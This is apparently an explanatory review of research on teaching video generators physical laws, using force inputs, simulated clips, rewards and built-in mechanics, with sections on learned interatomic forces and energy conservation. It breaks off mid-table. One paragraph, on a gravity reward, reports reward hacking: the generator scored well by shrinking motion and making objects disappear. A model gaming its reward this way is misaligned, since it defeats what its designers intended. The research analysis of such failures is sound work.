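A caption can ask for a gentle push to the left, but it is a poor way to specify exactly where the push lands and how hard it is. Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Force Prompting*, gave a generator the push itself. Almost no real footage comes with a record of the forces in it, so they used simulated training clips:

- 12,000 clips show two to four balls on the ground, one of which starts rolling after an invisible push. Some are footballs and some are bowling balls, which have four times the mass.
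- 11,000 clips show a carnation swaying after a poke.
- 15,000 clips show up to 64 flags in the wind. These train a separate model for forces that act on the whole scene.

Each clip comes with the direction of the force and its strength F on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale has no conversion to newtons.

The generator, CogVideoX, turns a picture and a caption into a video. To give it a force as well, the researchers drew the force as a second video. For a push, a soft bright spot starts at the point of contact and moves in the direction of the push at constant speed. If w is the width of the picture, the spot travels a total distance of

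(1/8 + 3F/8) · w

The object doesn't have to follow the spot. A poked flower, for example, swings back while the spot keeps going. For wind, every pixel has the same three numbers, 2F − 1, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the wind's direction.

A ControlNet, a trainable copy of the generator's first six layers, takes this second video as input. The generator's own weights stay frozen, and the ControlNet's output enters through connections whose weights start at zero, so at first the generator behaves exactly as before. The loss is still the error in restoring a noisy clip and has no term for forces. But the force helps predict which way the ball will roll, which reduces that error, so the copied layers learn to use it. Training took about a day on four graphics processors.

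The models then worked on photographs of things they had never seen pushed. The wind model, trained only on flags, moved smoke, snow and hair. A toy train followed its circular track when poked. Raters compared these videos with videos from two models that were given the force in words, one of which had been fine-tuned on the same simulated clips. The table shows how often raters preferred the model with the force input, as a range across three kinds of motion. A rate of 50% means no overall preference.

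| Force | Compared with | Follows the force better | More realistic physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Original CogVideoX | 67–73% | 48–50% |
| Push | Fine-tuned on the same clips | 62–79% | 52–55% |
| Wind | Original CogVideoX | 84–97% | 48–53% |
| Wind | Fine-tuned on the same clips | 57–71% | 48–70% |

The force input gave people better control, but the physics mostly looked no more realistic than before. Gillman and colleagues acknowledge that they control the physical abilities a generator already has and don't try to improve them. In the wind test, the advantage was much smaller over the model fine-tuned on the same clips, so much of it came from the clips, not the force input.

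The generator depended heavily on variety in its training clips. When every clip showed a single ball, poking one hot-air balloon moved all the balloons in the picture. When every clip showed a single flag, a woman's arm billowed like cloth and smoke did not respond to the wind. Leaving words such as "wind" and "breeze" out of the training captions also caused more failures, such as fog that stayed still. This suggests that the words helped connect the new input with what the generator had already learned about wind.

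The researchers also tested whether the model accounts for mass. Footballs rolled farther than bowling balls given the same push, at all eight strengths tested. But the training clips showed the same two kinds of ball with the same difference, so this result shows little more than that the model learned its training data. The evidence from other objects is more interesting, but it consists of a few examples judged by eye. One book slid farther than a stack of books, and a wooden ornament swung more than an iron one.

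### Asking for an effect instead of a cause

*Goal Force* (Gillman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task. The user marks the push that an object should receive, and the generator has to produce a video in which something delivers that push, such as a ball rolling into the object.

Researchers trained a ControlNet for the video generator Wan 2.2 on 12,000 simulated clips of colliding balls, falling dominoes and a swaying carnation. The control video has three channels: the push that starts the action, the push that the target should receive and, optionally, the objects' masses. For each collision, the simulator supplies both pushes, and the researchers hide one at random. Given only the push on the target, the model can reproduce the clip only by generating the ball that causes that push. The model learns to infer causes from effects this way, without any change to the loss.

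To test this, the researchers made 22 scenes in which several objects could strike the target but an obstacle blocked some of them. In one scene, for instance, a cue lay in front of one of the balls on a pool table. They generated 50 clips per scene and discarded those with visual faults, such as objects appearing from nowhere. An unblocked object started the motion in 898 of the remaining 1,006 clips (89%), while choosing an object at random would succeed at most a third of the time. The success rate is 82% if the discarded clips count as failures. Scores ranged from 55% to 100% across scenes. In most failures, the target moved by itself.

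This test records which object hits the target but not how hard it hits. A separate test with balls kept the desired push the same, varied the masses and measured how fast the model sent the ball. The researchers expected a heavier target to need a faster ball and a heavier ball to need less speed. The model matched these expectations in all four comparisons in a familiar setting and in three of four in an unfamiliar one.

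The first expectation is wrong if the marked push is really a force. In a head-on collision without energy loss, a ball of mass m₁ and speed v gives a resting target of mass m₂

speed = 2m₁v / (m₁ + m₂)  and  impulse = 2m₁m₂v / (m₁ + m₂)

where the impulse is the force multiplied by the time it acts. Suppose the ball weighs 1 kg. To give a target a speed of 1 m/s, the ball must travel at 1 m/s if the target weighs 1 kg and at 2.5 m/s if it weighs 4 kg. To give the target an impulse of 1 kg·m/s, it must travel at 1 m/s for the light target and only 0.625 m/s for the heavy one. The model sent faster balls at heavier targets, so its "goal force" behaves like a goal speed.

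### Simulated drops

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested simulated video on one task, in which a video generator receives a picture of an object in mid-air and must show it falling. For reference, they filmed 361 real drops, hanging each object from a thin wire so that it started at rest.

They fine-tuned Open-Sora, an open video generator, on 5,000 simulated two-second clips of falling household objects, using its ordinary loss and no force or mass labels. They then added a reward stage, in which the generator makes a whole clip, a program scores it, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. The scoring programs compared the generated clip with the simulated one by the object's outline, depth, or optical flow (the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next).

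| Generator | Position error, real drops | Position error, simulated drops of new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 | 0.140 |
| CogVideoX | 0.138 | 0.101 |
| Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| Open-Sora, fine-tuned | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Open-Sora, fine-tuned, then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.022 |

Before fine-tuning, objects in Open-Sora's videos typically hung in the air. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 clips put the model well ahead of the commercial generators of the time, and using 20,000 didn't help further. The reward gave a smaller gain than fine-tuning. The flow reward improved the object's path but made its outline match the simulation less well. The outline reward improved the outline match and changed the position error by at most 0.004.

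The fine-tuned model did worse on drops from outside its training range. In the picture, the height of a falling object is

y(t) = (f/Z) · (Y₀ − ½gt²)

where f is the camera's focal length, Z is the distance from the camera, Y₀ is the starting height and g is the acceleration of gravity. The training clips had heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres and distances of 1 to 3 metres. With heights up to 2.5 metres and distances up to 5 metres, the average error in the time of landing doubled from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. A fall from 2.5 metres takes only 0.71 seconds, so this is a large error. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one that is farther away and higher up.

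Li and colleagues tested this ambiguity in a separate experiment. They built training clips in which one picture could lead to several correct falls, with distances spread evenly between 2 and 18 metres. The starting height Y₀ is proportional to the distance, so the heights are spread evenly too. Since t² = 2Y₀/g, the probability of a landing time t grows in proportion to t, so a fall of about 1 second should be twice as common as one of about half a second.

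Each fall the model generated matched a real fall from the height and distance that its duration implied, but the landing times were wrongly distributed across clips made from the same picture. The researchers generated 128 clips for each of 50 pictures, and for all 50 a statistical test rejected the correct distribution. With samples of this size, the test detects only fairly large differences, of about 13 percentage points somewhere in the cumulative distribution. Such errors matter to a planner that weighs risks, though not to a film-maker who needs only one believable fall.

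### A reward for constant acceleration

The PISA rewards compare each clip with a simulated one, but a reward can also check a law directly. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used this kind of reward for five kinds of motion: free fall, horizontal throws, angled throws, and sliding up or down a ramp. In each, the object has constant acceleration until it hits something.

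They fine-tuned Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated clips and then trained it further to reduce two penalties. The first uses the optical flow φ:

R = ‖φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)‖²

If the acceleration is constant, the distance an object moves per frame changes by the same amount each time, so the expression inside the bars is zero. The table shows this calculation for a single object.

| Motion | Distance moved in three successive steps | φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1) |
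|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 1, 3, 5 | 5 − 6 + 1 = 0 |
| Fall at constant speed | 3, 3, 3 | 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 |
| No movement | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Correct landing | 5, 7, 0 | 0 − 14 + 5 = −9 |

The penalty therefore contains no information about gravity. In the test by Gao and colleagues, released generators dropped balls at a nearly constant speed, and the penalty doesn't distinguish such a fall from a correct one. It also penalizes correct landings, which appear in the two-second clips because balls dropped from the training heights land within 0.55 seconds. The penalty compares flow at fixed pixels, so it is above zero even for a perfect fall, wherever the object enters or leaves a pixel, but zero for a still picture.

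Training on the first penalty alone led to reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the designers wanted. Average movement fell by two thirds, and some objects disappeared. The second penalty, the distance between V-JEPA 2's representations of the generated and simulated clips, prevents this. Le and colleagues call it "mass conservation", reasoning that an object's appearance gives some indication of its mass, but in practice it keeps the object in the picture. Even with both penalties, clips had 30% less movement than before the reward stage.

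| Test | Measure | Fine-tuned only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, inside the training range | Position error | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| | Acceleration error | 3.32 | 3.04 |
| Simulated, outside the training range | Position error | 0.130 | 0.121 |
| | Acceleration error | 6.15 | 5.16 |
| Real drops | Position error | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| | Acceleration error | 18.4 | 18.2 |

The out-of-range clips had higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. The penalties helped there too, but the acceleration error remained far higher than on in-range clips. A model that had fully learned the law would not show such a gap. The penalties, which check a law, also had no clear advantage over the flow reward from the PISA work, which compares clips. On the same data, the flow reward lowered the acceleration error by 18%, against 8% for the two penalties, but it lowered the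 position error by less.

### V-JEPA 2's representation as a target

The physical signal in Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, comes from neither a simulator nor a law. They kept Wan 2.2 frozen and added a second network of the same design, which they call the physics branch. While Wan removes noise from the video, the branch removes noise from V-JEPA 2's representation of the same video, and the two exchange information as they go. The loss has a term for each:

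L = L_video + α · L_physics

Both terms are ordinary flow-matching errors, and α sets the weight of the second. The researchers start α at zero, raise it gradually, and reset it whenever the branch's gradients grow too large. The model takes a caption and, optionally, some opening frames, and generates a video along with a predicted V-JEPA 2 representation.

The training set was about 400,000 ordinary clips that nobody had chosen for their physics, so the branch's only supervision comes from V-JEPA 2. The branch can therefore learn only the physics that V-JEPA 2 represents, which includes a good deal about whether objects persist and much less about weight or friction.

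Phantom scored better than Wan on all three physics tests. On VideoPhy, where a trained model judges physical common sense, Phantom scored 37.9 and Wan 25.2. On the harder VideoPhy-2, Phantom scored 71.7 and Wan 69.2. On Physics-IQ, given one frame, Phantom scored 29.6 and Wan 22.1. Phantom scored lower on Physics-IQ, 27.5, when given an opening clip instead. This is odd, because a clip shows how fast things are moving, which should help a model that is supposed to track physical dynamics.

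Better physics may not account for all of Phantom's gain. Shen and colleagues compare Phantom with the original Wan, which was not trained on the 400,000 clips. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of Wan trained on the same clips without V-JEPA 2. Phantom also followed captions better than Wan, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from better modeling of scenes in general. Its videos were less varied, with a diversity score of 46 compared with Wan's 65. The researchers suggest that implausible videos had inflated Wan's score, but a narrower range of outcomes would also lower Phantom's.

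### Stated values of gravity and friction

A video generator that had learned mechanics should produce the right motion when someone changes the gravity, friction or starting speed stated in the prompt. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with simulated scenes of household objects, such as a book that slides into a can. A program replays each scene in the simulator with many values and finds the value whose motion best matches the generated video.

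On correct clips, this method recovers gravity with an error of 3.6%. The best of ten generators, MiniMax H3, had an error of 73.5%. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, its objects fell as if g were 11.8 m/s², which is more than on Earth. Three of the ten had already had extra training meant to improve their physics, with uneven results. One of them, PhysRVG, follows friction better than the Wan model it started from, but it follows gravity and speed worse. Its objects cover about 1% of the correct distance, while the Wan model's cover 6%. Measures that compare pixels can miss these errors in motion. A clip that only repeated the first frame beat all ten generators on three such measures.

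The researchers then fine-tuned Wan on clips from a set of 72,000, with the values in the captions, and added a small network that reads the numbers directly. The gravity error fell from 95% to 69%, and the speed error from 86% to 46% in the better of two versions. On four kinds of interaction left out of training, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%. The improvement transferred to these new interactions, but the transfer was limited because they used familiar objects and ranges of values.

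Better values did not reliably lead to the right events. In some pairs of scenes, a small change decides the outcome. For example, only the faster of two books knocks the can over. With the standard prompts, the original model never got both outcomes right, while the fine-tuned versions did about 15% of the time. With more detailed prompts, one of the fine-tuned versions did worse than the original.

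### How much the physical signal adds to plain fine-tuning

Most of the measured gains come from showing a generator correct clips. In the dropping task, ordinary fine-tuning more than halved the error on real drops, and the best reward then removed another 12%. Li and colleagues brought the gravity error down to 71% by fine-tuning with the values only in the caption, and adding the network that reads numbers lowered it by two more points. That network also lowered the errors on unfamiliar interactions, but it came with extra training, so its contribution is unclear. Force inputs are a partial exception, because raters found that they steer a generator better than words do.

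This matters because force labels are easy to get only in simulation, while real footage would require someone to install sensors. Force readings could supply facts that film leaves out, such as the weight of a closed suitcase, but none of these studies used measurements from real sensors. In the *Force Prompting* clips, a ball's appearance always revealed its mass, so the labels didn't have to supply it.

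### From simulated to real scenes

Every study that measured both simulated and real scenes found that models did worse on the real ones. After fine-tuning and the flow reward, the position error was three times as large for real drops as for simulated ones. The improvements were also smaller on real scenes. The two penalties of Le and colleagues lowered the position error by 12% in simulation but by only 1% on real drops. The overlap score on real drops rose by 19%, but only from 0.020 to 0.024, so the generated object was still almost never where the real one was.

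Before the penalties were added, their fine-tuned model had a position error of 0.172 on the real drops, close to the 0.175 that Li and colleagues measured for Open-Sora without fine-tuning. It therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about real falls from 50,000 simulated clips, while Li and colleagues cut the error to 0.076 with 5,000. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different inputs and training scenes, but it suggests that the choice of simulated scenes matters more than their number. Li and colleagues had matched their simulated camera heights and distances to those in the real recordings.

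A simulator also supplies only the physics its designers chose. The falling and sliding objects in these clips are rigid, the camera doesn't move, and nothing tears or spills. In tests on real videos, Li and colleagues found lower errors for gravity and for friction on ramps, both of which their simulated clips had taught.

### What pretraining supplies

Most of the evidence that models transfer to phenomena without labels comes from the force inputs, and pretraining explains much of that transfer. A model that learns about wind from flags can move smoke because it is built on CogVideoX, which had already learned from ordinary video how smoke moves. Li and colleagues got clearly worse results when they replaced Open-Sora's trained weights with random ones and trained on the same 5,000 clips. Pretraining probably also helps explain why, in the earthquake study by Li and colleagues, Wan could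 swing a photographed lamp after further training on rendered lamps only.

The generator's weaknesses also carry over. In the *Force Prompting* tests, wind applied to someone's hair sometimes turned their face too, probably because people in ordinary footage tend to face the wind when their hair blows back. CogVideoX has trouble making objects roll if they aren't round, so when a user pushed an egg, the egg moved in the right direction but seemed to float.

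## Building physical laws into the model

A generator trained with force inputs, simulated clips or rewards can still move objects in any way that lowers its loss. An engineer can instead write part of the mechanics into the network, which makes some wrong motions impossible, so the training data don't have to rule them out. But real objects may not obey the equation the engineer chose.

### One energy function

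A plain network that learns a pendulum takes the position q and the momentum p (mass times velocity) and outputs how fast each of them changes. Nothing ties the two outputs together. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced them with a single function. Their network outputs one number, H(q, p), and the motion follows from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

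These are Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century form of mechanics in which H is usually the total energy. For a mass on a spring, with mass and stiffness both set to 1, H is q²/2 + p²/2, so dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. Training adjusts the network's H until its slopes match the recorded rates of change, without giving the network this formula.

Whatever H the network learns, the motion keeps it constant:

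dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · dq/dt + ∂H/∂p · dp/dt

= ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0

The researchers compared this network with a plain one on five small problems. The test error measures how well a network predicts the rates of change. The energy error measures how far the energy strays over a long rollout. The table shows all values multiplied by 1,000.

| System | Test error, plain | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
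|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies in orbit | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum seen in pixels | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

In most rows the two networks fit single steps about equally well, but over a long rollout the plain network's small errors add or remove energy. For the spring, 25 short recordings were enough training data. For the pixel task, another network compressed pairs of small images into two numbers that served as q and p.

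The real pendulum loses energy to friction, which the Hamiltonian network can't represent, and the network's test error was nearly three times the plain network's. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. Conserving energy also doesn't guarantee accurate positions. When they tried three bodies in mutual orbit, the Hamiltonian network conserved energy far better than the plain network, but both had test errors about as large as the spread between runs.

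### Gravitation from 30 years of planetary positions

A network with a different kind of structure did lead researchers to Newton's law of gravitation. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of data and tested it on the next three.

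1. For every pair of bodies, a small network takes the displacement between them, along with one adjustable number for each body, and outputs an arrow.
2. The program gives the second body the same arrow reversed. This is Newton's third law.
3. It adds up the arrows on each body and divides by that body's number to get an acceleration. This is Newton's second law, so the arrows act as forces and the numbers as masses.
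4. Training adjusts the network and the 30 unknown masses until the accelerations match the observed ones. The Sun's mass stays fixed at 1.

The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the arrows. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G M₁M₂ r / r³

where the r on top is the displacement and the r below is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law.

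| What the researchers supplied | What the procedure found |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs and add up | How force depends on distance |
| Newton's second and third laws | How force depends on the masses |
| Only relative positions matter | The value of G |
| Random rotations of the training data | The mass of each body relative to the Sun |
| Logarithmic scales for distance and force | |

The formula forecast the orbits better than the network it was extracted from, whose paths began to deviate after several months. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely pull on anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The orbit transformer had the same identifiability problem, since its training data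 left out the planets' pull on one another.

The built-in laws may not account for the whole difference from that transformer, because the two studies differ in other ways. Lemos and colleagues trained on accelerations, and the bodies in their study attract each other. They also limited the formula search to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with the distance supplied as an input, while the search on the transformer's output could use sines and exponentials. They didn't train a plain network on the same records. The experiment shows that these assumptions and this data are enough to find the law, and Lemos and colleagues say they couldn't have found it without the assumptions.

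### Video models that integrate motion

Latent Dynamics Reasoning, the model with a built-in integration step that Li and colleagues tested on coloured balls, reduces each frame to a list of coordinates, which are the centre and spread of each feature its encoder detects. From three opening frames it gets the coordinates s, their velocity v and their acceleration a by subtraction. It then repeats three updates:

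a ← a + f(v, s)

v ← v + a

s ← s + v

Only f is a learned network. If f outputs zero, the acceleration stays constant. For example, if a ball has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units at successive time steps, its velocities are 1 and 3 and its acceleration is 2. The next velocity is then 5 and the next position is 9, which is correct.

For three of the five test tasks (a ball at constant speed, a thrown ball, and a ball that grows or shrinks steadily), the right output is therefore zero, and the model needs to learn only the visual part of the task. Excellent extrapolation on these tasks mostly shows that the engineers put in the right equation. Bounces and collisions are a better test of f, because the velocity changes suddenly at contact. The table gives position errors for single-task training at the higher of two resolutions.

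| Task | Diffusion, in range | Diffusion, out of range | Built-in integration, in range | Built-in integration, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Growing or shrinking ball | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Two balls, after they collide | 0.070 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

Outside the training range, the model's error after a collision grows by about two thirds, while the diffusion model's grows almost fivefold. So f learned something about contact that carries over to new speeds. When the researchers removed the integration and had the network predict the change in s directly, the average out-of-range error over all five tasks rose from 0.057 to 0.273.

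The model draws each new frame by moving the pixels of the last frame it received. A version trained only on red balls moving right could therefore handle a blue square moving left, a case in which ordinary diffusion models tend to change the object. However, the model may not capture changes in an object's appearance, such as a colour that shifts over time. It has 4.1 million parameters, compared with the diffusion model's 106 million, and runs 143 times faster. All the results come from single training runs on very simple scenes.

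### Learning the forces in real clips

*LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) applies built-in mechanics to 1,616 real video clips of twelve kinds of motion, including sliding, falling, swinging and deforming. The model sees 6 frames and predicts the next 10. A user marks the object in the first frame, and a pretrained vision network tracks its horizontal and vertical position, angle, size and length. Another small network turns these five numbers into a code for the clip, which sets the object's mass, its potential energy V and the friction it meets.

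These quantities define a Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Mechanics in Lagrange's form derives the equation of motion from it, and LaWM uses a version for discrete frames as its transition. With a constant mass M and a time h between frames, it amounts to

M · (next velocity − present velocity) = h · (−∇V + F)

Here −∇V is the force from the potential energy, and F includes friction and any outside force, such as a robot's push. V also depends on the next position, so the model solves the equation in four rounds of correction. The friction terms can only remove energy, which fixes the weakness the Hamiltonian network showed on a real pendulum.

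LaWM's average error was 0.368, where 1 is the typical spread of positions in the training data, and the best of seven conventional systems had an error of 0.615. Most of that lead comes from better tracking. LaWM's tracker locates the object to within 19 pixels, while the tracker in the other systems locates it to within 61. When Xiao and Ghaffari gave every model the same tracked coordinates, a small plain network had an error of 0.355, slightly lower than LaWM's 0.368. Even that plain network had some mechanics built in, because it continued the motion in a straight line and learned only the correction.

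The built-in mechanics helped more on unfamiliar motion. With equal coordinates and three kinds of motion left out of training, the models with Lagrangian mechanics had errors of 0.375 to 0.436 on those kinds, compared with 0.439 to 0.488 for the others. The best model left out friction and the code for the clip, and it had done worst in the ordinary test. LaWM also did best on four of five tests that moved a measured quantity, such as pendulum length, outside its training range. These gains were much smaller than those on simulated balls.

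The learned parts correspond loosely to physical quantities. The push that LaWM inferred on ramps rose with the steepness of the slope (rank correlation 0.72), and it inferred about five times as much drag for a damped swing as for steady motion. It didn't recover absolute values, which is unsurprising because the input is in pixels and the distance to the camera is unknown.

### Leaving the motion to a simulator

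A simulator can compute all the motion, so the network only has to generate the images. Xiao and Ghaffari list several systems that couple a video generator with a simulator. Some, such as PhysGen, use rigid-body mechanics. Others use the material point method, which represents matter as particles, so it can handle objects that deform. NewtonGen combines learning with explicit equations of motion. A network learns the equations from simulated videos, separately for each type of motion, and they guide the generator.

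The simulator computes the object's path from its equations, so the path always obeys them. But a person or another model has to guess the object's mass, friction and unseen far side from a picture. If the guess is wrong, the video still obeys the equations but shows a different object.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists have the force labels that video researchers lack. To simulate a crystal or a liquid, they need the force on every atom at every moment. Density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method, computes these forces accurately but slowly. Each calculation gives the energy of one arrangement of atoms and three force components per atom. Networks that replace this calculation learn from up to billions of such numbers (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024, *The dark side of the forces*). Atomic simulation is therefore the best place to test whether a network can learn a law from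 force labels alone.

A network that predicts the forces on atoms can be built to conserve energy. The simulation program supplies Newton's second law by turning those forces into accelerations. The true forces are the negative slope of an energy, F = −∇E, so moving atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. A network can guarantee this by outputting only the energy E and computing the forces from its slope. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that outputting the forces directly instead cuts the computation for a simulation by a factor of two to three.

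Force accuracy alone doesn't settle whether a model should predict forces directly or compute them from the slope of the energy. On liquid water, Bigi and colleagues found about 30% higher force errors with direct prediction. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, trained the same network both ways. On a large set of crystals, the force errors were almost identical, at 43.6 meV/Å for direct prediction and 44.0 for the energy slope, but in simulations the energy drifted badly only with direct prediction.

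### Why accurate forces can still create energy

Imagine an atom circling anticlockwise in a bowl-shaped energy, where the true force is −k(x, y). Suppose a network's forces are

F = −k(x, y) + 0.01k(−y, x)

The second term is a sideways push that makes the force wrong by 1%. A network that gets k wrong by 1% has an error of the same size, but its atom keeps circling forever at a slightly wrong speed. But the sideways push always points in the direction the atom is moving, so on a circle of radius r it does work of 0.01kr × 2πr per lap. The atom's total energy is kr², so the energy grows by about 6% per lap and doubles after about 11 laps.

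A standard training loss scores forces one arrangement at a time, so it can't distinguish these two errors, which differ only in how the force changes from place to place. As *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) explains, a smooth force field comes from an energy only if ∂F_a/∂R_b = ∂F_b/∂R_a for every pair of coordinates a and b. In the example, the two sides are −0.01k and +0.01k.

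Real networks have this flaw. When Bigi and colleagues simulated water with a direct-force network trained specifically on water, the water heated up by about 7 K per picosecond. With a general-purpose network called ORB, it heated up ten times faster. A simulation may need to run for thousands of picoseconds. A thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds, can hide the problem without fixing it. In one ORB simulation, a thermostat kept the average temperature within 1 K of the target while the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold.

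More data and larger networks have not removed the difference. *MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a newer ORB network, both trained on the same large collection of materials.

| Measure | Direct forces | Slope of an energy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in formation energy (meV per atom) | 34 | 36 |
| Error in stiffness under pressure (GPa) | 48 | 15 |
| Typical factor by which thermal conductivity is wrong | 2.3 | 1.15 |
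| Energy drift in silicon (meV per atom per picosecond) | 4.5 | 0.00008 |

An energy drift of 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond would heat a silicon crystal by roughly 17 K per picosecond. Heat conduction depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy, and small errors in the forces become large errors in those derivatives.

A small energy drift doesn't prove that a model conserves energy either. The same comparison included a direct-force network with 153 million parameters, whose energy drifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 meV per atom per picosecond. Its predicted thermal conductivities were still typically about a ninth of the correct values.

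Networks trained only on force labels, even enormous numbers of them, have learned accurate forces but only approximate conservation of energy. Bigi and colleagues expect violations to shrink as networks become more accurate, and the violations may one day be too small to matter. Adding the condition on the forces' derivatives to the training loss would help, but checking it in full takes about three evaluations per atom for every arrangement of atoms.

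Computing forces from an energy doesn't by itself guarantee that a simulation conserves energy. Many networks consider at most a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the learned energy jumps when a slight movement replaces one neighbour with another. Fu and colleagues found that this limit alone broke energy conservation while barely changing the force error. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), a network drifted more than a hundred times as much before it finished training as it did afterwards.

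Researchers have therefore begun to test directly whether models obey the law. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) puts 64 networks through 14 checks that need no quantum calculations. One check is to push one atom and measure how the force on a second changes, then push the second and measure how the force on the first changes. The two results must match if the forces come from an energy. With further training, one network's errors against reference data fell while its energy surface got worse, until simulations with it failed.

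### Using both kinds of force

Hybrid methods keep most of the speed of direct force prediction while still conserving energy. In one such method, Fu and colleagues first trained a network to predict forces directly, then removed its force output and continued training with forces calculated from the slope of the predicted energy. This took 40% less training time and gave a lower error than using energy-derived forces from the start.

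Another way is to use both kinds of force in the same simulation. The program takes several small steps with direct forces, which are faster to compute, then corrects the velocities using the difference between these and the forces from the energy. Bigi and colleagues made this correction every eighth step. Their results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run took about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

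Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, computed the small time steps with a 287,000-parameter network trained to imitate one with 9.5 million. They built in two rules that take little computation to enforce: the forces turn with the molecule, and they add up to zero. The scheme ran 15% to 30% faster than it did with a small energy-based network.

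Predicting forces directly may be enough when a long simulation isn't needed. To find the most stable arrangement of a crystal, a program only has to move the atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a direct-force network that did this better than a leading energy-based one, though its developers don't offer it for general simulations of moving atoms.

### When the equation is wrong or incomplete

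Atoms are unusually well suited to built-in laws because researchers know that the forces come from an energy, know what the objects are, and have a label for every force. For everyday scenes, at least one of these is usually missing.

A built-in equation can leave out something real. In the solar system study, the network received only displacements and masses, so it could not have learned the small velocity-dependent corrections in general relativity that shift Mercury's orbit, however much data it had. A plain network could in principle learn them. Leaving out friction matters more in daily life, and engineers who include it have to choose its form. LaWM allows drag that grows with speed and a constant rubbing force, which describes a sliding block fairly well but not a tyre that grips and then slips.

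Contact is also difficult to model, because a hard impact changes momentum almost at once, while a smooth energy function changes it gradually. The learned energy would have to rise almost vertically at the surface of every object. The objects in contact also change from moment to moment. LaWM describes a single object and leaves out interactions between objects.

Physicists know the equations for fluids, but water in a glass has far too many moving parts to describe with a short list of coordinates, and a camera records only the surface. Even dedicated simulators approximate the smallest eddies. Researchers have mostly applied Hamiltonian networks to systems that a few numbers can describe, as *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) notes.

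Before a model with built-in mechanics can apply any of these equations, a person or another network must also identify the objects. Lemos and colleagues had a list of 31 bodies with exact positions, and LaWM's user marks the object by hand. Film of a kitchen comes with no such list, and it's unclear how many numbers are needed to describe a crumpling paper bag. A video generator trained on prediction doesn't need the objects identified, so it can produce some motion for the bag, though that motion may be wrong.

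## Why a good predictor may lack the causal law

An engineer who writes an equation of motion into a model knows which law the model follows, even if that law is wrong for some objects, such as a crumpling paper bag. For a model trained only to predict, the evidence that it has a law is mostly its record of accurate forecasts. Critics argue that no such record, however long, can show that the model has a causal law. The argument has four steps.

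1. Different physical systems can produce the same observations.
2. If the training loss only scores predicted observations, it is equally low for a model of any of these systems.
3. The systems respond differently when something outside them changes, such as a push.
4. So a low prediction error doesn't show that a model would predict the effect of a push correctly. Nor does a probe that reads a physical quantity from its activations.

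### Two springs that swing in step

Suppose a camera films two identical-looking blocks on a frictionless table, and a spring connects each block to a wall. Block A has a mass m of 1 kg and a spring with a stiffness k of 100 N/m, which means that a force of 100 newtons would stretch it by a metre. Block B has a mass of 2 kg and a spring of 200 N/m. If you pull a block aside and let go, it swings with the period

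T = 2π√(m/k)

The period is about 0.63 seconds for both blocks, because it depends only on the ratio of mass to stiffness, which is the same for both. A model that treats B as another A will predict every frame of both films correctly. Its loss is as low as that of a model with the right values, and a million more films of free swings would not distinguish the two models. Hanging the blocks from the ceiling wouldn't help either, because gravity stretches a spring by mg/k, which is also the same for both.

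A steady push with force F shifts the midpoint of a block's swing by F/k, where k is the stiffness of its spring. A 10 N push shifts it by 0.10 m for block A and 0.05 m for block B. A model that has learned only the ratio of stiffness to mass, k/m, can't predict both shifts correctly.

| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Period of a free swing | 0.63 s | 0.63 s |
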